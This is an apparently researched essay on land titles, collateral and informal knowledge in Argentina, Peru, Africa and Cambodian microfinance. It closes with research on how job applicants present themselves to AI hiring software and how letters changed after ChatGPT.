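
1 − p > c / (v/r).

Here v/r is the price of the home. For an inheritance, the right-hand side is 2,300/11,700, so an heir does best to wait until the lack of papers costs about 20% of the home's yearly worth. The figure for a purchase is 27%, yet buyers registered more often than heirs. Galiani and Schargrodsky suspect that transfers within a family carry less risk, presumably because relatives and neighbours already know who the heir is.

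Informal sales in the area produced their own paperwork. Sellers proved possession with electricity or water bills, receipts for building materials, school enrolment records and signed statements from witnesses. One common contract transferred only the building, so the seller didn't have to claim to own the land. Such papers can persuade a buyer who is able to question the neighbours, but they don't give a distant lender or a judge the single clear record that de Soto wanted.

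The missing documents can also trap people. A resident called Griselda lived on a plot that was still in her dead mother-in-law's name because the family could not afford to register the inheritance. She had separated from her violent husband, but they couldn't pay for a divorce or legally divide the property. He lived in a room at the back and still sometimes hit her. Her neighbours knew who lived where, but that could not help her evict him.

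The same problem threatens programmes elsewhere. *Using Registry Data to Assess Gender Differentiated Land and Credit Market Effects*, a study of urban land reform in Lesotho, criticizes many governments for subsidizing mass titling without making sure owners could afford to transfer the titles later.

### Leaving the house unguarded in Peru

Peru's titling programme began in 1996 and was much larger. Teams went from one neighbourhood to the next and gave titles at almost no charge to residents who could show they had lived on eligible public land since before the programme. By December 2001, nearly 80% of eligible residents had become registered owners.

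Erica Field compared neighbourhoods that the teams had reached with those still waiting. She also used families who already had titles as a comparison, in case the two groups of neighbourhoods had been changing differently. In *Property Rights and Investment in Urban Slums* (2005), she found that titling raised the rate of housing renovation by 68%. Most of the increase was in small improvements, such as new walls or floors, and people paid for most of it without credit. Renovation also rose among households that had not borrowed. Two thirds of those who received titles said they felt much more secure.

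Secure titles also freed residents' time. Alejandrina Matos Franco, who sold cassettes on the street in Lima, told a reporter that her mother looked after the house while she worked, for fear that someone would seize it. Field (2004) found that titling reduced the share of households that kept someone at home to protect property by 36%. Titled households worked 17% more hours in total than households still waiting for a title. Field (2007), in *Entitled to work*, adds that adults took over work that children had been doing.

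Galiani and Schargrodsky found no such change near Buenos Aires. In their 2011 review of the evidence, *Land Property Rights and Resource Allocation*, they suggest the difference may depend on whether households are short of workers. Unemployment was high among adults in the Argentine settlement and almost no children worked, so families probably had someone at home anyway, and anyone a title freed from guarding the house would still have needed to find a job.

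Titling also changed how Peruvian neighbourhoods protected property. In the untitled settlements, residents' groups allocated plots and helped defend them. People in titled communities were much less likely to take part in these groups and more likely to have used the courts. Field treats this as a gain, since the state had taken over work that neighbours used to do unpaid. The gain is less certain for a family that can't afford a lawyer, like Griselda's, if it later needs the group's help.

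### What the banks looked at

Few mortgages followed land titling in Peru, although de Soto had hoped that titles would lead to many private ones. *The Mystery of Credit* (Calderón Cockburn, 2002) reports that the government had issued 1,134,000 titles by the end of 2000, but that in 2001 the registry for the titled settlements contained only 12,388 mortgages, or about 11 for every 1,000 titles.

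In 1999 about 9,000 titled households in Lima got bank loans to improve their homes, all from two public institutions that charged a subsidized rate of 7%. Private banks made home-improvement loans to some households without titles but to none in this group. A quarter of families in untitled homes earned about $750 a month, compared with 12% of families in homes titled by the programme. The titling programme had concentrated on newer settlements, where officials could identify owners quickly, and people in the older settlements it passed over tended to have higher incomes. Calderón Cockburn concludes that private banks judged applicants by steady employment and income.

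Field's 2005 article supports the same conclusion. By 2000, only the state housing bank had begun accepting the new titles as collateral for loans, and her data contained no business loans secured by them.

The banks' position makes sense given how little they could recover from a small house. Suppose it costs $3,000 to take a defaulter to court, the bank has an even chance of winning an eviction, and a repossessed house sells for 70% of its value. The bank would spend $3,000 to recover an expected $2,100 from a $6,000 house, so its threat to repossess isn't credible. From a $60,000 house, it would recover an expected $21,000. Both titles are equally valid, but only the one to the more expensive house is useful as collateral. Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak reached a related result, in which better-secured collateral helps borrowers in the middle range of wealth and does little for the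 poorest or the richest.

For many poor farmers, borrowing against their land is too dangerous because losing it could threaten their survival, according to LandLinks, a website on land rights.

The title was also a poor proxy for repayment capacity, because it recorded who owned a house, not whether that person would have money every month. When a deed took 43 months to get, having one at least suggested that a family was persistent and not desperately poor. Once officials gave titles to whole neighbourhoods for almost nothing, lenders could probably learn even less from a title about the person holding it. But ownership is exactly what matters to a would-be squatter or an official planning an eviction, so a title could provide security even if it persuaded no lenders.

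Results elsewhere in Peru are mixed. *Titling, Credit Constraints, and Rental Markets in Rural Peru* (2008) found no overall gains in 2004–06 for the farmers it studied, but higher farm income and investment among those who could not borrow as much as they wanted. *Propertyless in Peru, Even with a Government Land Title* found no improvement in rural credit and reported that people preferred to enforce their claims by private rather than public means.

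Titles do sometimes lead to credit. *The Effect of a Land Titling Programme on Households' Access to Credit* found that households in Osasco, Brazil, borrowed more from commercial banks and less from relatives after titling. Titles also improved access to credit in Cambodia. The link de Soto drew between titles and credit can hold where lenders will accept land as collateral and can sell it if the borrower defaults, but he was wrong to expect titles to create those conditions on their own.

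### Ghana's fallow fields and Benin's boundary stones

Many rural Africans hold land under customary rights, which depend on belonging to a family or community. Chiefs or elders administer these rights. Everyone in a village may know who farms a field, but that doesn't always protect the farmer, because people with power can decide what to do with that knowledge. Markus Goldstein and Christopher Udry studied this in Akwapim, Ghana, where farmers restore the soil by leaving fields unplanted for several years. In their review, Galiani and Schargrodsky report that farmers there had about a one in three chance of losing a plot in any year they left it fallow. People without a local political or social office therefore left their fields fallow for at least three fewer years than influential farmers did, and lost a large part of their potential harvest.

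A title may not solve this at a reasonable cost. In Madagascar, Hanan Jacoby and Bart Minten compared titled and untitled plots belonging to the same households and found that titles had no effect on investment or productivity. They calculated that titling was worth its cost only for plots larger than six hectares, which made up 3% of their sample. If community rules already protect most farmers, registering their land in a parallel state system may mainly protect them from people who would use that system to take it.

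Benin tried a cheaper approach that started from customary claims. The government chose the participating villages through lotteries. Teams mapped the fields with residents, agreed with them on who held each one, and marked the boundaries with stones. Landholders could then get certificates. Goldstein, Kenneth Houngbedji and colleagues compared villages that won and lost the lotteries in *Formalization without Certification?* (2018). At the time of their survey, the mapping was finished but few people had received certificates.

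Farmers in the chosen villages had nevertheless shifted towards trees and other crops that take years to bring a return, though this had not yet raised productivity. Women there became more likely to leave their land fallow, which suggests they were less afraid of losing it. They also moved some of their farming to unmapped plots outside the village, apparently to guard them, much as families in Lima had kept someone at home to guard their property.

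Most farmers didn't have a certificate, so the investment can't have depended on using certificates as collateral. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the stones from that of the public agreement about who held what. A later study by Liam Wren-Lewis and colleagues (2020) found that the programme reduced forest loss in the chosen villages, with no sign that clearing had moved elsewhere. Their surveys suggest that farmers felt more secure and that villages managed their forests better.

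### Rwanda registers the whole country

Rwanda completed a national land registration programme in 2012–13. According to IGC's *Land tenure regularisation* (2019), some local authorities had already set up their own registers without waiting for the central government. In a 2011 World Bank survey, 96% of households wanted the new documents and 69% were willing to pay for them. The most they would pay averaged 1,134 francs a plot, about two dollars.

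*Pilot Land Tenure Registration in Rwanda* found significantly more investment in land in the pilot areas soon after registration. Many plots then changed hands, but the study rejected the hypotheses that owners were selling in distress or that the transfers disproportionately involved women's land.

National registration also seems to have supported some lending. Duponchel, Ali and Deininger (2016), in *Using Administrative Data to Assess the Impact and Sustainability*, report $2.6 billion of mortgages secured on land and property in 2014–15. The total doesn't show how much went to small farmers or how much banks would have lent without the programme. Registered sales suggest a sharp divide between city and country. In one year, they covered 5.6% of residential land in Kigali, the capital, but only 0.1% of agricultural land outside it. Household surveys confirmed that many rural transfers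 went unregistered.

Rwanda therefore risked repeating what happened near Buenos Aires. In its survey brief, the World Bank warned that the cost of registering later transactions could push poor people back into informal tenure, and suggested that richer urban owners might subsidize rural ones. The government posted nearly 400 land managers around the country so that people could register land closer to home. *Improving Sustainability of Land Administration through Decentralized Service Provision* found that the managers increased registered sales but not registered inheritances. A son who takes over his father's field in front of the whole village may see no need for a state record, which is more obviously useful to someone buying land from a stranger.

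A lender may be unable to take land even when the title is valid. The anthropologist Parker Shipton studied lending among the Luo of western Kenya, where the state had registered individual owners. He found that lenders had great difficulty auctioning a defaulter's farm, because relatives lived all around it and would not accept an outsider.

### Wives, younger brothers and herders

Those relatives had claims to the land that the title did not record. A village might consider a field to be Kofi's, while his wife grows groundnuts on one side of it, his younger brother expects a share when he marries, and herders bring their cattle to eat the stalks after the harvest, leaving manure behind. If an official registers Kofi as sole owner, a later buyer can learn from the register who owns the field, but not that the others use it or expect a share, as the neighbours know.

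Registration can strengthen a wife's claim if the rules require her name. The law that transferred the land near Buenos Aires awarded each title to the household head and their spouse or partner, and 95.2% of titled plots had a woman as owner or co-owner. *Environmental and Gender Impacts of Land Tenure Regularization in Africa* (Ali, Deininger and Goldstein, 2011) found that registration pilots in Rwanda improved access to land for legally married women, while women in informal unions fell behind. Many couples without a marriage certificate considered themselves married, and their neighbours would have agreed, but a woman needed the certificate to get onto the land title.

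Officials can also use discounts to persuade husbands to share a title with their wives. In an unplanned settlement in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania, Daniel Ayalew Ali and colleagues randomly offered households discounts on land titles, and made some of the discounts conditional on naming a woman as an owner. Nearly all the households that bought a title under this condition named a woman, and the condition did not reduce demand. A small discount was evidently enough to change the minds of men who would otherwise have left their wives off the title.

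Adding a second name to a titling form does little for people who use land for only part of the year. Kenya's Maasai herders once held large areas jointly as group ranches, which let them move cattle to wherever rain had fallen. Esther Mwangi studied how several of these ranches were divided into individually titled plots. Many members supported the change because they feared losing land to others. Members of the committees that divided the land, and their friends, tended to get larger plots, while widows, young men and poorer herders did worse.

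The new owners had firmer legal claims, but a single plot in a dry region may get no rain for months, so some families agreed to graze their animals on one another's land again. Those agreements depended on the families knowing and trusting one another, and a buyer from outside would not have found them in the land register.

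## Land titles as loan collateral in Cambodia

Land titles in Cambodia led to credit, as de Soto had predicted. Microfinance lenders there came to secure most of their lending on land, whereas private banks in Peru showed little interest in poor families' titles. The average Cambodian microfinance loan grew from $409 in 2006 to $4,578 in 2023, according to CAO's *Compliance Investigation Report Regarding IFC’s Exposure to Financial Institutions in Cambodia* (2025). The 2023 figure may include some loans to larger businesses. As a share of the country's income per head, the average loan rose from 67% to 188%.

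The Office of the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO) investigates complaints about the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies. IFC had invested, directly or through funds, in the six lenders that CAO examined. CAO and IFC agree on much of what happened to the borrowers but disagree about whether IFC's rules required it to prevent this.

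### Hard, soft and communal titles

The Khmer Rouge abolished private land ownership in the 1970s, so Cambodia later had to build a system of titles almost from nothing. Since passing a Land Law in 2001, the state has been registering plots area by area, with help from foreign donors. IFC's *Management Report in Relation to the CAO Compliance Investigation Report* (2026) describes two kinds of title for individuals. A hard title is a certificate of ownership in the national register. It gives the strongest legal protection, but transferring it takes longer and is taxed at 4%. A soft title is a letter in which local officials confirm who possesses a plot. Most landowners have only a soft title, and they can sell their land without paying the tax.

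A soft title records informal knowledge, since the commune chief who signs it may know who has farmed the plot for twenty years. A lender in Phnom Penh can't check the title against the national register, which doesn't cover soft titles, and someone else may hold one for the same land.

The 2001 law lets Indigenous communities hold a third kind of title, for land they own collectively. Cambodia recognizes 24 Indigenous peoples, about 400,000 people in all. Members of a community can farm its land, but they can't mortgage it or sell it to outsiders.

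| Title | Where the record is | Can it secure a loan? |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | National land register | Yes |
| Soft | A letter from local officials | Yes |
| Indigenous communal | A state title in the community's name | No |

### How an officer approves a loan

The six lenders (ACLEDA, Amret, Hattha Bank, LOLC, PRASAC and Sathapana) grew out of charitable lending programmes of the 1990s and are now among Cambodia's ten largest banks and microfinance companies. They used to rely on group loans without collateral, much as Grameen Bank did. Borrowers then wanted larger loans, the lenders wanted to grow, and by the late 2010s most lending was to individuals who pledged land.

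The government may have hastened the change in 2017, when it capped interest at 18% a year. Under the cap, a $300 loan can earn at most $54 a year, which may not cover the cost of an officer's visits. Loans of $500 or less fell from 44% of the total in 2016 to 17% in 2019. IFC lists the cap among the causes of larger loans, along with rising land prices, competition and the pandemic.

Under the lenders' procedures, a credit officer estimates the family's income and expenses, gets a report from the national credit bureau and values the land. If the lender approves the loan, it keeps the title until the family has repaid. Monthly debt payments are supposed to stay below 70% of income. CAO reviewed a random sample of loan files at five of the lenders and found that they calculated this ratio. CAO could not tell whether they always based it on the income a family had left after expenses, as international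 guidance recommends, or on the family's whole income.

Suppose a farming family earns $300 a month and spends $220 on food, school, seed and everything else, leaving $80. On a four-year loan at 18%, it would pay $29.37 a month for every $1,000 borrowed.

| 70% limit applied to | Highest monthly payment | Largest loan |
|---|---|---|
| The whole $300 | $210 | about $7,150 |
| The $80 left after expenses | $56 | about $1,900 |

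A $5,000 loan would cost this family $147 a month. The loan easily passes the first test, although the family could pay only $80 a month without cutting its spending.

The estimates of income and debt had other weaknesses. Lenders commonly counted the earnings, but not the debts, of relatives who had not signed for the loan. Only one of the six lenders seemed to allow thoroughly for failed crops, lost factory jobs and similar risks. The credit bureau's reports omit informal loans and are in English, which most credit officers don't speak. When CAO's investigators asked several officers to explain the section on total loan limits, each gave a different answer.

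### Why the plot replaces the income estimate

An officer who is unsure about a family's income can look at its land instead. Let *p* be the chance that the family can't repay from income, *D* what it owes, *V* the value of its plot, and *s* the share of that value the lender could recover. The lender's expected loss is

p × (D − sV),

or zero if sV is larger than D.

If the family owes $5,000 on a plot worth $10,000, and the lender can recover 60% of the plot's value, the lender would get $6,000 from the land. It would lose nothing even if the family couldn't repay from income, so it has no financial reason to find out whether they can. If the plot were worth only $5,000, the lender would recover $3,000, and its expected loss would be $2,000 times the probability of default, so it would have good reason to ask about the harvest.

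Under the microfinance industry's client-protection standards, lenders should not use collateral as a proxy for repayment capacity or accept property that a family can't live without. None of the six lenders ruled out taking a family's main home or the land it lived on, and some told loan officers to ask for the family's "most important" land. Borrowers told CAO that officers had used the value of their land to persuade them to borrow more than they had asked for.

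In Peru, court costs could make a small house useless as collateral. Cambodian law also requires lenders to go to court before taking a borrower's land, but they hardly ever go to court over microloans. They rely on the family to sell the land, which costs the lenders very little.

### Three years of punctual payments

Suppose the farming family borrows $5,000 to pay for medical treatment, so the loan doesn't raise its income. The monthly payment is $147, but the family has only $80, so it borrows the other $67 each month from a moneylender who charges 5% a month, the low end of the usual range in Cambodia. At the end of each year, it takes out a new loan from the original lender, on the same terms and just large enough to pay off both debts.

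| Time | What the family owes | What the lender has recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $5,000 | A new loan |
| After 1 year | $5,127 | 12 payments on time, first loan repaid |
| After 2 years | $5,290 | 24 payments on time, second loan repaid |
| After 3 years | $5,498 | 36 payments on time |

If the family then sells $5,498 worth of land, the lender will record the third loan as repaid in full. The family will have paid $2,880 from its income and given up more than half its plot, leaving it less land to earn a living from. Its credit record will have stayed perfect throughout, which would help it borrow more.

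A real family might miss payments, or use the loan well and prosper. The example shows only that a lender's records can look the same whether a family repays from profits or by selling its land. A study cited by CAO found that half of the loans issued in 2017 refinanced earlier ones. Between 2015 and 2020, the number of borrowers grew by 14% and their loans by 158%, while the economy grew by 39%.

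Land values can't protect lenders indefinitely if many families have to sell at once. ACLEDA, the largest of the six, made a profit of $148 million in 2023, but 5.39% of its loan portfolio was non-performing. IFC reports that bad loans have been rising across the country.

### Officers, targets and village chiefs

Lenders did all this without credit-scoring software. One of the six lenders had a digital tool for assessing income, but its officers still worked out earnings from seasonal crops by hand. About 65,000 credit officers work in Cambodia, and lenders commonly reward them for loans made and debts collected. Only three of the six also took some account of how officers treated borrowers, for example by considering complaints against them.

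The Institute for Development and Peace (INEF) at the University of Duisburg-Essen studied the industry for the German government in 2022. It found that villages where about 60% of households were in debt received 450 visits a month from lenders' representatives. In their training materials, some of the lenders told staff to keep visiting people who might not be ready to borrow. Some borrowers later told IFC that their credit officer had encouraged them to disguise what a loan was for. The false entry served both the officer and the borrower, and the file looked sound to head office.

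Officers did draw on informal knowledge, asking neighbours and local officials about a family's other debts and relying on chiefs to confirm who held a plot. But the lenders also used the chiefs' standing in the village to sell loans and collect debts. A 2017 ministerial order barred local officials from helping lenders collect debts unless a court required it. Five of the six lenders nevertheless had policies of asking for such help, and CAO obtained twelve letters, dated 2019 to 2023, inviting or summoning late payers to meetings with the authorities. IFC and one of the lenders replied that chiefs have a legitimate role in mediating disputes.

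Many villagers don't clearly distinguish a private lender from the state, so a summons from the chief can seem legally binding. Some borrowers thought a lender could sell their land if a payment was one day late. One lender had a written policy that staff should encourage people with overdue debts to sell their collateral, and should ask local officials to help persuade them.

### What happened to the 18 households

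Two Cambodian organizations, LICADHO and Equitable Cambodia, filed the complaint in February 2022 on behalf of borrowers who feared retaliation and asked to remain anonymous. CAO published its findings on 18 of them. Fifteen said their livelihoods had shrunk after they sold farmland or other productive assets to repay debts. Four of the eleven who lived mainly by farming had sold all or most of their farmland. Ten had taken children out of school to help repay, and six had reduced the amount or quality of their food.

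CAO's investigation team spent three weeks in Cambodia in March and April 2024. It met all 18 households, visited eight branches and interviewed 28 managers and officers there. It also telephoned 30 borrowers, five chosen at random from each lender's list, including people who were paying on time. Seven of the 30 had struggled to repay after crops failed or animals fell ill.

The strongest evidence is the lenders' own policies, training materials and loan files, which show how they assessed borrowers and what they told staff to do about late payers. LOLC did not provide loan files for review. The accounts of harm are harder to check. Most complainants had no formal papers for their land sales, and because their names were confidential, the lenders could not give their side of each case. Advocacy groups brought these 18 people forward because they had been harmed, so their cases can't show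 how common such harm is. CAO says it did not evaluate the whole industry.

Larger surveys have mixed results. The INEF study found that some borrowers sold land, ate less or took children out of school to pay debts, but it described coercive collection as rare, at less than 1% of cases. In a survey of 2,939 borrowers by the research company 60 Decibels, 2% said they had felt pressure to sell something to make a payment. If that rate held for all of Cambodia's 1.47 million microfinance borrowers, about 29,000 people would have felt such pressure. Only 40% of those surveyed strongly agreed that their lender's staff treated them fairly and respectfully, compared with 68% of clients elsewhere in Asia.

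A family may also sell land without being told to, because it sees no other way to repay a loan, so a question about pressure to sell will miss some of the losses. The lenders' own association found in 2023 that 24% of the households it surveyed spent more than 70% of their monthly income on debt. That is above the limit lenders are supposed to apply when they approve a loan, though incomes may have fallen afterwards or families may have borrowed elsewhere.

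Most borrowers, then, do not report the treatment that the complainants described, but far more than 18 households seem to be in serious difficulty.

### Communal land as collateral

In Indigenous areas, people changed how they held land so they could borrow. A family that farmed a plot inside communal territory could ask a local official for an individual soft title to the plot and take it to a lender. According to a news investigation cited by CAO, officials kept issuing overlapping titles, often for payments of $50 to $100 each. Seven of the 18 complainants were Indigenous, and all seven had pledged soft titles that overlapped with their community's land. Four of the lenders had accepted these titles.

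CAO cites research, including work in the north-eastern province of Ratanakiri, which found that some communities gave up formal recognition of their communal land to keep their access to credit. IFC also says some communities are turning away from communal registration because applications take too long and communal land can't serve as collateral. Others may have valued credit or the freedom to sell more than collective protection. Still, by accepting only certain kinds of land document, lenders gave communities a reason to divide land they had held together.

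Dividing the land also affects people who never borrowed. In most Indigenous communities in the north-east, land passes from mother to daughter and daughters stay in their mother's village, which gives women some economic protection. If a mother sells her plot to repay a loan, her daughters lose it too. Sales to outsiders can break up forest that the whole community uses.

Five of the seven Indigenous complainants sold land to other members of their community, and two sold to outsiders. IFC argues that the five internal sales did not harm Indigenous land or communities, and says that conflicts over the other two have since been resolved. This is a fair point about the community's territory, but the families who sold still lost their fields.

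Lenders' staff told CAO that they didn't accept communal land as collateral. In practice they found it hard to check whether a plot was communal, because the national registers lack information on communal land and soft titles. Lenders mostly asked local officials, some of whom were issuing the overlapping titles. Residents could often have told them where the communal land lay, but one complainant said the lender never asked whether his plot was part of it.

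Community representatives told CAO that Hattha Bank returned 16 overlapping soft titles to villagers in Ratanakiri in May 2022. In August 2024, the banking and microfinance associations announced rules against using communal titles as collateral and encouraged unsecured lending to Indigenous people. Such lending is possible, at least for small amounts, since more than half of LOLC's loan accounts in 2023 had no collateral, and most of those loans were under $3,000.

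### The reply from IFC and the lenders

IFC accepts that the harms were serious, but first argues in its defence that microfinance has also done a great deal of good. A 2019 World Bank study found that the share of Cambodian households borrowing from formal lenders quadrupled between 2004 and 2016. Many had previously depended on moneylenders, and their new loans ran for longer and cost less. Between 2020 and 2024, IFC and its partners helped three of the lenders serve about 400,000 small businesses a year. Borrowers who pledge land can also get a lower interest rate and more time to repay.

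Cheaper credit benefits someone who would otherwise pay a moneylender 5% a month. It is less clear that it made borrowers richer, since trials in other countries found little effect on average income. Cambodia's economy was also growing by 7% to 8% a year for most of this period, so borrowers' incomes could have risen without the loans.

IFC also disputes that its clients' loans caused the complainants' troubles. All 18 had also borrowed from other lenders, some since 2007. Droughts, floods, falling crop prices and the pandemic had reduced what they could pay. IFC concludes that no single loan can be blamed. It adds, and the complainants confirmed, that none of its clients enforced a claim on the complainants' land or took part in the sales. But Cambodian lenders almost never go to court over microloans, so the absence of seizures is weak evidence of why families sold.

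IFC also helped to build safeguards. The credit bureau, which opened in 2012, now holds records from 199 institutions on about 5 million people, roughly half of the adult population. It lets a lender see what an applicant owes to other members, which Andhra Pradesh's lenders could not do. Voluntary guidelines, introduced in 2016 and tightened in 2018, limit how many loans a person can have and discourage risky refinancing. By May 2024, such refinancing had fallen below the industry's ceiling of 5%. Lenders also restructured loans for more than 285,000 borrowers during the first year of the pandemic. Loan contracts have used standard terms since 2023 and now list telephone numbers for complaints.

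All six lenders obtained client-protection certificates between 2015 and 2021, and four earned the highest grade in 2025. A certificate is useful to a distant investor for the same reason that a title is useful to a lender, but it may also leave out what happens in the village. CAO found that IFC had reviewed the lenders' written policies before investing, but had rarely interviewed borrowers and had not monitored whether the lenders followed those policies afterwards. IFC says its supervision was more active, with yearly visits and interviews with lenders' staff, but accepts that monitoring needs to be stronger and is introducing new procedures.

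The lenders did not answer the complaint in writing when CAO was deciding whether to investigate, but they later described their rules to CAO and IFC. They said they were committed to fair treatment and tended to regard harmful advice by staff as isolated incidents. One pointed out it offers up to six months without payments after a flood, drought or illness. All agreed to review the 18 cases. The lenders felt nine further complaints, which CAO was handling through mediation, undermined their own complaint systems and took up resources. But when IFC met the complainants, 17 of the 18 had not known those systems existed.

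Finally, IFC argues that its environmental and social policy protects workers and surrounding communities from the business that a loan pays for, rather than from the loan itself. On this reading, if a borrower plants cassava, the policy covers harm that the field does to the neighbours, but not the borrower's loss of the field to debt. IFC says that it manages risks to borrowers separately, through its standards for responsible finance, as most other development banks do.

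CAO replies that the policy excludes neither borrowers nor microfinance. The policy commits IFC to ensuring that the costs of development don't fall disproportionately on poor or vulnerable people, and many of the borrowers are poor or vulnerable. It also requires IFC's clients to follow good industry practice in managing social risks, which CAO says includes the industry's rules on repayment capacity and collateral. IFC objects that those rules are a matter of consumer protection and that CAO has no power to widen the policy retroactively.

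In IFC's view, extending the policy to land pledged by Indigenous borrowers could also backfire, because lenders might stop lending in Indigenous areas if they had to treat all such land as off limits.

### The board sides with management

CAO sent its report to IFC's board in October 2025. The board approved management's plan on June 23, 2026, according to CAO's public case record, *Cambodia*. In a statement the next day, the board said "there has been no policy noncompliance" (quoted in Human Rights Watch, 2026). The head of CAO, Janine Ferretti, resigned on June 25.

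Under the plan, a consultant will help the 18 complainants take their cases to the lenders' complaint systems or to national bodies, and CAO will monitor this support. Possible remedies include smaller or later payments and lower interest. CAO had also recommended that IFC consider debt forgiveness and help for other struggling borrowers. IFC answered that national rules on restructuring don't provide for forgiveness, and that a wider scheme would undermine the existing complaint systems. Human Rights Watch criticized the plan for offering no compensation or return of land, and for relying on complaint systems that both it and CAO had found ineffective.

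In July, CAO announced that the board had barred it from taking new complaints about microlending and told it to suspend work on open ones. *International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report on microfinance*, by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, reports ten such cases in Cambodia and one in Rwanda. The World Bank had announced in June that it would merge CAO with its two other complaint bodies to simplify the process for the people who use it.

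The decision was still drawing criticism in the autumn. The TriplePundit opinion article *At the World Bank, “Efficiency” is Code for “Weak Accountability”* (2026) called the board's decision to overrule CAO unprecedented. Militzer (2026), in *Is the World Bank to Blame for the Cambodian Microfinance Crisis?*, argued that the World Bank and IFC bear considerable responsibility for Cambodians' excessive debts. Ekdawi (2026), in *World Bank Group Doubles Down on Risky Strategy Despite Microlending Gaps*, warned that the group was expanding microfinance in unstable places without adequate safeguards.

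The board ruled on whether IFC had broken its policy, and that policy may change. IFC's safeguards were under review in October 2026, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Fragile Remedy, Tempered Hope* (2026). Among other development banks, the Asian Development Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development recently limited consumer protection under their environmental and social policies to product safety, while the European Investment Bank has included borrower protection since 2022.

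## Job applicants who know that software will judge them

Employers, like lenders, have to choose among strangers. For much of history they avoided this by hiring relatives, people who came recommended and people with a good local reputation. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) dates the change to the twentieth century, when large firms and industrial psychologists introduced the structured job interview. Software now does part of the interviewer's work and much of the reading that comes before the interview.

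### From the résumé filter to the voice on the phone

An application may pass through software several times before a person looks at it. The simplest filters search a résumé for keywords or check how much an applicant has written. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes a recruitment company, PSG Global Solutions, that gives its online applicants an "engagement score". The score rises with the amount of detail they provide, and the company drops people with low scores before any interview. Large language models can rank whole résumés. Some employers then use asynchronous interviews, in which applicants record answers to set questions with no interviewer present, and software or a recruiter scores the recordings later. AI voice agents phone applicants and hold a conversation.

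Avery and colleagues cite estimates that more than half of American firms use AI somewhere in recruitment, and that 94% to 98% of the Fortune 500, the country's largest companies, do so. Their sources date from 2021 to 2025, so use is probably higher by now. The figures don't show how often software rejects an applicant without anyone checking the decision.

### Sounding more analytical

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies of whether people describe themselves differently when they expect an AI to assess them. The studies had 13,342 participants, mostly recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay.

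In one of these studies, 1,138 people completed two surveys at least four days apart. They rated, from 1 to 7, how well statements such as "I would figure things out logically" described them. The researchers told some participants that an AI would assess their answers, told others that a person would, and did not mention assessment to the rest.

| Expected assessor | Average analytical rating, first survey |
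|---|---|
| None mentioned | 5.42 |
| A person | 5.60 |
| An AI | 5.85 |

People also polished their answers for a human assessor, but they changed them more than twice as much for an AI. Those who had a different assessor in the second survey changed their answers, averaging 6.00 for the AI and 5.52 for the person.

If an employer had accepted only people with ratings above 6, 27% of participants would have qualified with an AI assessor but not with a human one. The researchers chose that threshold as an example, and others gave similar results. Some of the 27% would have passed the threshold by chance, however, because few people answer a questionnaire the same way twice.

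Participants also played down other traits. In a study of 513 people applying to an imaginary college, the average rating for intuition was 4.82 with a human assessor and 4.20 with an AI. In exploratory results, people assessed by an AI also presented themselves as less creative, less willing to take risks and less concerned with ethical and social considerations.

These ratings had no consequences, so Goergen and colleagues also ran a study in which the answers counted. They told 1,789 people, truthfully, that a ranking task would decide who could join a research pool. Participants ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The ranks of the analytical attributes add up to 10 if they fill the top four places, 18 if the two kinds are evenly mixed, and 26 if they fill the bottom four. The median total was 18 for people who expected a person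 to assess them and 16 for those who expected an algorithm, about the same as moving one analytical attribute up two places.

Freelancers on the job site Upwork responded in a similar way. Among 278 applicants for work as an event planner, those who expected an AI assessor rated themselves as more analytical than the others did, averaging 4.41 rather than 4.02 on a scale from intuitive to analytical. The researchers couldn't guarantee that chance alone determined who saw which version of the job.

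### A guess about the machine

The participants knew almost nothing about how the AI would score them, so they relied on a common belief that machines emphasize analytical traits. In the college study, they rated their agreement that the assessor emphasized these traits at 5.79 for the AI and 4.19 for the person.

The studies didn't test whether hiring software favours analytical people, and Goergen and colleagues warn that the belief may be wrong. An applicant who plays down her feel for people would then be hiding a strength and gaining nothing. If the belief is right, the employer ends up choosing partly by who is most willing to exaggerate. The response model from the Kenyan experiment applies in either case, except that applicants react to the reward they imagine and can tick a higher number with almost no effort.

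Participants responded differently when researchers challenged their beliefs about the algorithm. In one study, the researchers asked people to write down reasons why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong, and the median rank total rose from 18 to 20, the same as with a human assessor. In another, they told people it was a mistake to think algorithms can't process emotion and intuition, and asked for a reason why an algorithm might focus on them. The median was then 21, compared with 20 for a human assessor and 19 for an algorithm without the correction. That it exceeded the human-assessor median suggests that these participants were still tailoring their responses to the assessor and had only changed their minds about what it would reward.

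Having a person make the final decision also helped. The median was 18 with an AI assessor, 19 when an AI handled the first stages and a person decided, and 20 with a human assessor. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, cites two studies in which a manager's review after an AI rejection improved applicants' opinion of the employer, but notes that the studies do not show that the reviewed decisions were fairer or more accurate.

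New York City and Illinois require employers to disclose some uses of AI in hiring, and the European Union's AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems from December 2027. Applicants who are told only that an AI will assess their application have to guess what it rewards. A fuller notice would remove the guesswork but could lead to gaming, as publishing the formula did in Nairobi.

Some applicants already treat the interview as a performance. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026) collected 167 Reddit comments about getting through AI interviews. People described memorizing answers, having language models write them, and using AI voices to deliver them. One had "smiled like a maniac, nailed the keywords", and hoped the AI liked the lighting. People who post such comments are probably more frustrated than most applicants, so we can't tell from the collection how common these tactics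 are.

### Cover letters after ChatGPT

A letter written for one particular job can be a signal of the kind Spence described, because a good programmer quickly sees what the job needs, while a weaker one would struggle to write anything specific.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested whether letters still work like this on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short remote jobs. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with budgets of $30 to $250. The jobs drew 2.7 million applications, each with a price and a short letter. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the site introduced its own tool for writing letters in April 2023.

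The researchers had a language model grade letters on nine questions, such as whether the applicant had read the details of the post and understood how complex the task was. Scores ran from 0 to 18. A letter got no marks for tailoring if it was almost identical to another by the same person. The site also recorded how long applicants took to apply after opening a post, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

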